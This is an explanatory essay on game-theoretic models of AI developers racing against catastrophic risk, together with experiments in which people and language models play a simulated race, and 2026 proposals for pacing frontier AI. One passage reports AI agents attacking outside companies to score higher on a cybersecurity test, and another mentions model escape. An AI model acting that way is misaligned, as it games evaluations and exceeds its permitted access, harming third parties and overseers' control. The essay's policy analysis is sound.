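Real developers can slow down when a rival does and speed up when a rival cheats, but a team that sets its safety level once, before the race, can't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when the ability to respond to a rival is enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, as human extinction would.

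### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year of work at full speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ until the threshold catches up, even if both have stopped developing.

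In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns yearly profits of e^(αA − βB). Full-speed work by the firm raises its profits at a rate α, and full-speed work by its rival lowers them at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate r.

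The examples below use made-up numbers: α is 30% a year, β is 20%, r is 15% and g is 0.5.

### When pacing pays more than racing

Suppose the firms are tied exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, or 10% a year, and they face the hazard λ. Measured in years of current profits, racing is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

If both pace at speed g, their profits grow by only 5% a year but they face no danger, so pacing is worth

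1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra yearly growth both firms get from racing, 5% in the example. At a hazard of 10%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits and racing only 6.7. At a hazard of 3%, racing is worth 12.5 years, so both firms prefer it. They do so even though racing then carries a 26% chance of catastrophe within ten years and makes catastrophe nearly certain in the long run.

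### When racing stops being an equilibrium

Two firms that would both be better off pacing may still race. Suppose one firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. If they are tied, slowing down does nothing for safety, because the rival pushes the frontier forward just as fast. If the firm is ahead, slowing down does reduce the danger for as long as it stays ahead. But it then gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. A leader slows down alone only if

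λ > (1 − g)α,

which is 15% in the example. Above that level, the belief that a rival will always race stops being credible. A firm that slows down from a tie hands the lead to its rival, and the rival would then rather slow down too.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium strategies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only | Racing together pays more than pacing together |
| 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but a leader won't slow down alone |
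| Above 15% | Pacing only | A leader slows down even if its rival never does |

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who head Google DeepMind and Anthropic, described something like the middle row in January 2026. Both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

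In the middle region, the firms can sustain pacing without outside enforcement by threatening to race forever if either ever stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium there.

But cooperation between firms may not be safe for the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is below α, the firms can sometimes earn even more by taking turns, with one racing ahead while the other waits. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 10%. Both firms prefer taking turns to pacing, but it exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would avoid.

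### Large leads and late starts

Under the pacing strategy, tied firms below the threshold race up to it. Tied firms slightly above it pause until safety catches up, then pace. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to the hazard for too long. In the example, at a hazard of 10%, firms pause only if they are no more than 1.6 years of full-speed work above the threshold, a gap that takes a 3.2-year pause to close. Firms that delay slowing down can therefore end up too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile.

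A firm that is behind races until it catches up, which adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the frontier. A leader on the threshold moves at speed g and lets the gap close only if its lead is modest. At a hazard of 10%, letting a close follower catch up is worth nearly 10 years of current profits to the leader. With a very distant follower, it is worth only about 5, since the leader's lead shrinks for years before the two firms start pacing together. Racing forever is worth 6.7, so a leader more than about 2.7 years ahead never slows down.

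In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a large lead makes a developer more careful, because the race ends once it wins. Here the race never ends, and a leader that slows down permanently loses part of its lead. Which description fits better depends on whether superintelligence ends the competition or is one more product in it.

### Faster safety progress and patience

If safety advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 2.5% and 7.5%. At a hazard of 10%, only pacing would then remain an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps because firms gain less by running ahead of it.

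With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as g approaches 1. The right half of the table covers a hazard that instead starts at zero and rises with the distance above the threshold. It shows how many percentage points each year of full-speed work beyond the threshold adds to the yearly hazard.

| Speed of safety (g) | Constant hazard: pacing possible from | Constant hazard: racing possible up to | Rising hazard: pacing possible from | Rising hazard: racing possible up to |
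|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 1.3 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% | 0.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Almost 1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

With a rising hazard, a firm may still race even when safety progresses at almost full speed. When g is 0.9, a firm that races for ten years ends up only one year ahead of safety, so the danger grows very slowly. The extra growth from racing is also small, but it and the danger shrink together as g approaches 1, and neither comes to dominate.

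Patience matters only if the hazard rises, because the worst danger then comes late in a long race, and patient firms care more about it. With g almost at 1, lowering the discount rate from 15% to 12% cuts the last figure in the table from 1.5 points to 0.6.

A higher hazard also favors pacing, so research that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, without raising the threshold, can lead firms to race again. If it cuts a constant hazard from 16% to 4%, the firms switch from pacing, with no risk, to racing, with a 33% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

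### Hidden capabilities

In the race described so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a model, rivals can't see it and it brings neither profits nor danger.

The lag lets a firm cheat before its rival can respond. With a lag of L years, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap, so the cheater earns higher profits until the catastrophe occurs.

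| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which the firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

These lags look long because development in the example is slow. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and the one-year lag would become about five weeks. The variant also ignores the danger from internal use. A model that escaped from a company's servers would be dangerous before its release, so secrecy is probably worse than it appears in the table.

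Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. With this openness, a firm that cheats loses the head start that makes cheating worthwhile. Models in which firms choose only once, such as that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, leave out this benefit.

### When stopping is final

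Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pause and restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and that stopping is permanent. Unlike in the first paper, the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, as if some unknown level of technology would set off the catastrophe. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

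Suppose the profit rates are as before, and the yearly hazard starts at 5% and grows by about 22% a year. The firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β, or 10%, after 3.5 years. By then the chance of catastrophe is 22%. But if one firm stopped there, the other would continue alone until the hazard reached that firm's own growth rate, α, which is 30%. In every equilibrium, both firms therefore continue for 9 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 71%.

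The comparison shows that the ability to restart matters, because a firm that has stopped for good cannot punish a rival that carries on. In the earlier model, the threat of a renewed race keeps both firms paused at intermediate hazards. Rules that make a pause hard to reverse could weaken this threat, unless they bind both firms at once.

Observation still helps a great deal in the harsher model. Once the hazard is above α, each firm wants to stop if the other does, and if stops are visible at once, both stop. Now suppose news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first then loses ground to a rival that is still racing, while the danger continues. If the average delay is longer than

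(λ − α + β)/(rα),

racing forever is an equilibrium, and catastrophe is certain. At a constant hazard of 40%, this limit is 6.7 years. With much faster news, the firms go only slightly past the point at which they would stop if they saw each other perfectly.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may be irrational and never stop. Faster news then gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what the firm loses by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

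In one example, a firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes more than 2.3 time units to arrive on average, it is an equilibrium for both firms to stop immediately. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. If it is shorter, a firm does better by stopping first. With the other numbers unchanged, however, this middle range exists only when the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. The example is therefore a weak argument against inspections among developers who trust each other even moderately.

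### Waiting to learn

In these models, waiting either lets safety catch up or ends the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes two states that compete to gain a decisive military or political advantage from a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting brings knowledge that makes the technology both more powerful and safer. Knowledge has three levels, and each state has some chance of moving up a level every period. A state at the top level can use the technology without risk.

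Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a catastrophe −1, where e is the enmity between the states. Suppose both states are at the middle level and both are waiting. Each has an even chance of eventually winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. If one state instead tries the weaker version, there is some probability q that this settles the matter, including a probability d of catastrophe. The attempt saves the state qe/2 in expected losses from defeat and costs it d. Both states keep waiting if

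qe ≤ 2d.

When q is 50% and d is 5%, the developers wait only if losing is at most a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Otherwise one acts while there is still a risk, although both would be better off if they could commit to waiting.

In the model, making the most powerful version safer can also raise the total risk. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3, in which one state starts ahead. If using the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, then in the safest equilibrium both states wait at first, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back at first. Below 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. Further improvements lower the total risk, because the states are already taking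 the largest gamble available.

This resembles the awkward result in the pacing model, but the mechanism differs. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one. Following that advice is risky because nobody knows where the thresholds are, and developers who already use their most dangerous systems need every improvement immediately.

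### When fear of losing makes waiting worthless

Tan reaches the bleakest conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where even an enormous catastrophe does nothing to slow a race. Two players compete to launch AGI, which is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. The launch costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both players suffer a loss of D, whoever launched. The payoffs are

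leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers leading to following whenever πV exceeds I. The loss D appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

Suppose the success probability is 80%, the cost is 1 and a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 20. Each player wants to launch first if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but launching has a positive expected value for the leader only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the size of the catastrophe widens the region, because the lower threshold stays at 1.25 while the upper one rises to 11.25.

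A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger motive to launch first. If it gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70%, launching first reduces its expected loss by 2. That is more than the cost of launching, so it would launch even if AGI were worth nothing. Such a player becomes more eager to go first as its fear of a catastrophe grows.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the most important option, which is waiting. If AGI is worth 3 in this example, the leader gets −2.6 by launching and −4 by following, while neither player loses anything as long as both wait. Waiting looks worthless only because Tan assumes that the rival will launch anyway, and leaves the option value of waiting to later research.

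The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is therefore about whether restraint by one developer changes what the other does. It also affects predictions. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the pacing model, however, a disaster that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 4% to 10% would make pacing possible where it had not been.

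Tan's assumption fits best at the very end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that reliable monitoring can calm both sides while neither is close to AGI. But a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to launch may launch an unsafe system first. Monitoring is therefore most useful if the developers agree early on what they will do when one of them gets close to AGI.

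### Safety research, extra rivals, armies and outsiders

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety progress arrives at a fixed rate and nobody pays for it. A pause therefore never slows safety research. If firms could pay for faster safety progress, those that pace would have a strong reason to do so, because only safety limits their growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would increase the value of pacing in the example by a third. Under a constant hazard, racing firms would gain nothing from faster safety progress. Each firm would still prefer the other to pay, because the threshold protects both.

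The model also has only two firms, and extending its formulas to a third suggests a mixed effect. If each additional rival reduced a firm's profits by the same amount, profits would shrink by 10% a year when all three raced, so all three would prefer pacing at any hazard. But a leader would still give up 15% of growth by slowing down alone, so racing would remain an equilibrium up to the same hazard as before. Trust also gets harder with more firms. If rivals choose independently, a firm that is 90% sure each of five rivals will pace is only 59% sure that they all will. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly suggests that restraint becomes less likely with more competitors, since each has a smaller chance of winning by waiting.

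Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If states care only about relative power, α and β are equal, and racing together gains them nothing. Both would then prefer pacing at any hazard, although racing would also be an equilibrium at hazards up to 15%. This is encouraging for diplomacy, but it depends on each state having time to respond. If a lead of a few months were enough to disarm a rival, the threat to resume racing would come too late.

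States may then need to offer each other something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that the pact is sometimes self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of the gap between the two states.

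Finally, the firms count only their own lost profits, not the deaths of everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about those deaths. A government could create a similar incentive by charging any firm above the safety threshold. At a hazard of 3%, where the firms in the example would otherwise only race, a yearly charge of 2% of a firm's value would make pacing as profitable as racing. A charge of more than 12% would eliminate the racing equilibrium. But the government would have to know where the threshold is to collect the charge. The firms in the model always know this, but real developers and regulators don't.

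## Experimental races with people and language models

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race keeps firms to a slower pace, but this would work in practice only if real firms respond to each other as they do in the model. Nobody can test this on real AI companies, but two studies from 2026 had people and language models play a simplified race. Both use a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). The danger in this game is a setback that wipes out a developer's own winnings, not a catastrophe for everyone.

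### Safe or unsafe, round by round

In each round, a developer chooses safe or unsafe work. Safe work costs extra and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe work has no extra cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The rivals share a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback. One that works unsafely in half of the rounds has a probability of p/2, so developers can choose levels of safety between the two extremes.

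Han and colleagues mainly compare the two extremes. Suppose a safe developer needs W rounds to finish. If the prize is far larger than the income along the way, the average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p) × sB/W | (1 − p) × sB/(2W) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s, where p is the risk from unsafe work and s is its speed relative to safe work. If unsafe work is 50% faster (s = 1.5), the safe pair does better when the risk is above 33%.

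Developers may still not choose safety at that level of risk. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whoever earns more. In a large population, safe work then tends to spread if it earns more than unsafe work against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Comparing the row totals in the table gives the condition p > 1 − 1/(3s), or p > 78% in the example.

Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where developers tend to work unsafely even though they would all be better off working safely. Above 78%, safe practices spread without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that requiring safety does harm, because developers earn more on average by taking the risk.

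The lower threshold depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but finish in two-thirds of the time, and the model counts this as a 50% gain, as if they could immediately start an equally valuable race. That makes sense for a series of ordinary products, but not for the first superintelligence. In the paper's main example, with a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, counting total winnings would lower the threshold from 33% to under 1%. The model also measures only what developers earn, so it does not justify a 30% risk to the public.

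The advice changes if the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about their income in each round. In the paper's example, two unsafe developers each earn 2 per round and two safe ones each earn 1, so unsafe work is better for them up to a risk of 50%, if nobody exposes it. But developers that start safe and then copy their rival's previous move can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers may be more careful than is best for their profits, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take risks. The objection about the public also applies to this recommendation.

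Adding competitors makes short races worse. Regulation then helps under a wider range of conditions, and safety no longer spreads by itself under any conditions, because a single unsafe developer can beat any number of safe ones.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Researchers later extended the game to look for remedies that work even if the regulator doesn't know how risky the race is. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. This punishment can make safety spread throughout the middle range of risk, but it also suppresses risk-taking where developers gain from it. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with safe rivals, avoid that side effect.

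*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who choose whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge binds only if both rivals make it, and only those who break it are punished. In the middle range, this produces more safety than punishment alone, because developers who want to be safe can recognize each other. Developers can still take risks openly by not pledging, which would be a serious weakness if the risk fell on outsiders.

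Unequal competition may also help. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They find much less unsafe work than when everyone competes with everyone, and suggest that regulators could concentrate on a small minority of developers.

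### People in a race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company in one race against a stranger. After every round, both saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got.

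Safe work moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of unsafe rounds multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

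With a maximum risk of p, the expected winnings in units are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If players can choose only between these extremes, all-safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk p is at least 51.5% (59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p)). All-unsafe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at most 92.1%, and it is the only equilibrium below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both are equilibria. The players would jointly prefer all-safe at any maximum risk above about 13%.

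Mutual safety is much less stable when players can choose how many rounds to play unsafe. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, playing one unsafe round carries a 10% chance of a setback and yields expected winnings of about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Fernández Domingos and Han find that once players have this option, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

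Copying the rival's last move can restore safe play, because a player who responds to a rival's unsafe round with an unsafe round catches up. Fernández Domingos and Han add two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90%, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium among the four strategies. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria are always playing unsafe, and starting unsafe and then copying. Players using either of these two strategies play unsafe in every round against each other.

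The participants responded far less to the risk than this. After the first round, they chose unsafe work 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later, and its difference from the other two is only just statistically significant.

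The result at a maximum risk of 90% is the most worrying, because a typical winner had roughly an even chance of losing everything. By the copying test in the original game, safety should spread in this experiment at any maximum risk above 66%, so a race at 90% supposedly needs no regulator. But the participants played only once, so they could not learn from experience or imitate more successful players.

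### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The rival's last move predicted unsafe play better than position in the race did. When a player had just played safe, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival's last move was unsafe, which would raise a 50% probability to 65%.

Being one step behind, a gap that takes two extra unsafe rounds to close, raised the odds of playing unsafe by about 34%, enough to move a 50% probability to 57%. This estimate applies only when both players had just played safe, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support.

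Even the effect of the rival's move is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The analysis they had originally planned allows each pair to have its own usual level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's move is less than half as large, the effect of position is about the same, and neither is quite statistically significant.

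A model in which players copy successful strategies reproduces the pattern across the three groups, but only if copying is weak and players often pick a strategy at random. The fit is not strong evidence for the model, because the amount of randomness was adjusted to match three numbers.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. The main comparison uses 60 players per model and 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People averaged 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

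The table shows how unsafe play changed with the maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The first row gives the copying model's prediction when players reliably copy success.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
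| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe work at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It chose unsafe work 33% of the time on average, which implies that it almost never did so at 60% either. At each risk level, it therefore nearly always made the choice that has the higher expected payoff when both players make it. Two unsafe players can each expect 61 units at 10% risk, slightly more than the 59 for two safe players, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. However, two copies of a model with the same instructions can coordinate much more easily than two rival companies.

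Individual models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the people. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied, and about half of its games matched none of the patterns. Its average was almost the same as the human average, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of what people did next, hardly predicted what GPT-5.4-nano did.

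Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. No model in the table changed that much when the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more players, though the theory might suggest it would. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of players.

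With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. Unsafe play puts players in the lead, which should make leaders look more reckless, so the opposite result gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But with a daring executive, leaders played unsafe more often, and GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference.

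It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17%. The seven larger models may well do better, but they weren't given the same test, so their moves can't be treated as considered strategies.

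### From the game to real laboratories

People in the human experiment seem to react to their rivals, which gives tentative support to models where developers adjust their speed over models where a developer sets its safety once and for all. But players who could see every move still chose unsafe work more than half the time, even when they would have earned far more by all choosing safety. Openness may make pacing possible, as Fudenberg and Koh argue, but it may not be enough to bring it about between strangers who cannot talk or sign an agreement.

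The predictions about leaders and followers remain largely untested. A player in this game could fall only a few steps behind, so the experiment can't show whether a developer with a large lead would become more careful, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, or refuse to slow down.

The small stakes and short races also limit what the experiments can show about real developers. Someone who gambles with a £2 prize may be much more careful with a company, and a laboratory has years to reconsider its decisions, with lawyers and a board to consult. Nine rounds also leave participants little time to build trust. These differences suggest that real developers could be safer than the participants, but they also face pressure from investors and governments that the game leaves out.

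The private setback matters most, because it lets a player avoid risk by losing the race. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing a rival who is always unsafe can start safe, copy the rival from then on and finish half a step behind. In a nine-round race this earns 16.6 units with no risk, while matching the rival throughout earns an expected 6.8. In a race that could end in human extinction, losing would not offer this protection, because the loser would die too. A version in which one player's setback wipes out both players' winnings would be a closer test, especially if some pairs could first agree on a limit to unsafe work.

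## Guaranteeing a risk ceiling and a limit on delay

The firms in the pacing model would gain from a common speed limit but may not slow down without one. Most participants in the experimental races didn't hold back on their own. In 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies began to propose rules that would bind everyone.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because regulators had already stepped in. Anthropic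 had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model.

The pressure grew after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, and that developers may have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

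In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weaker models of the time, but he calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself, but he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

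In August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, made the most concrete proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists four options.

| Option | Example | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power (compute) serves outside customers | That nobody is training better models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each part of the compute is doing |
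| Research lag | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk per month | The risk itself |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk cap, which it considers the best option if regulators can implement it well. Under the compute floors, safety research has to be public because auditors would struggle to distinguish it from capability research. A company that secretly used that compute to work on capabilities would pay for all of the work and have to share the results with its competitors.

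Critics question who benefits. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

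The worry has a basis, because a pause freezes the current ranking of companies. A rule that lets every company spend the same share of its compute on capabilities also keeps the one with the most compute ahead. But a rule that helps the leaders can still be good for the public, as it is in the pacing model whenever the firms prefer pacing. Karpf's objection is strongest against limits that companies set and enforce themselves, and weaker against the AI Futures Project's plan, in which the government sets the limits and outsiders check them.

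### Two promises and one unknown

A government that paces its own companies has to promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard, and a development deadline, which limits how many months later each capability milestone may arrive than it would at full speed. The deadline protects the country's lead over a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

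In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises. A lab divides its compute between serving customers (45% at full speed), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). Its compute doubles every six months whatever the rule. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The monthly hazard of a catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

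hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a model of capability F, Ḟ is the monthly gain in capability, and k(F) is the step hazard of each unit gained. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. Knowledge gained from an early model therefore reduces the risk from every later one.

The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows a 12-month delay. As Gan says, these numbers are judgments rather than estimates, and the AI Futures Project gave them only "for the sake of example".

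In this scenario, the hazard at full speed rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. A lab at full speed exceeds the ceiling after 13 months.

The model also requires an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces hazard, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a one-year pause at the start and calculates that, to produce it, research with the usual 5% of compute would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month.

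### The minimum learning time

A lab can't stay within the risk ceiling unless it learns enough about safety before it finishes the final model, and that learning takes time however well the lab arranges the work. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the ceiling, so the lab must learn enough to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

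With the usual 5% of compute, one halving takes eight months. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies the compute for safety by 20, but learning speeds up only 2.7 times, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute. A halving then takes 2.9 months, and 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. In general, the minimum learning time in months is

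ln(57)/(0.236 × a),

where 0.236 is the most knowledge a lab can gain in a month and a is the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario's assumption.

Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay allowed. Learning enough to meet the risk ceiling takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity it would take 34 months, so the lab would have to break the ceiling or miss the deadline. The lab can meet both only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed level. A regulator that can't rule out lower productivity can't guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever rule it writes.

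The formula also shows what stricter promises would require. The last column imagines that an agreement with the rival makes a three-year delay acceptable.

| Ceiling per company | Minimum learning time | Productivity needed with a 12-month delay | Productivity needed with a 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% a month | 17 months | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 1% a month | 19 months | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.16% a month | 27 months | 0.90 | 0.50 |

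A ceiling ten times as strict takes only ten more months, because each halving takes the same time as the one before.

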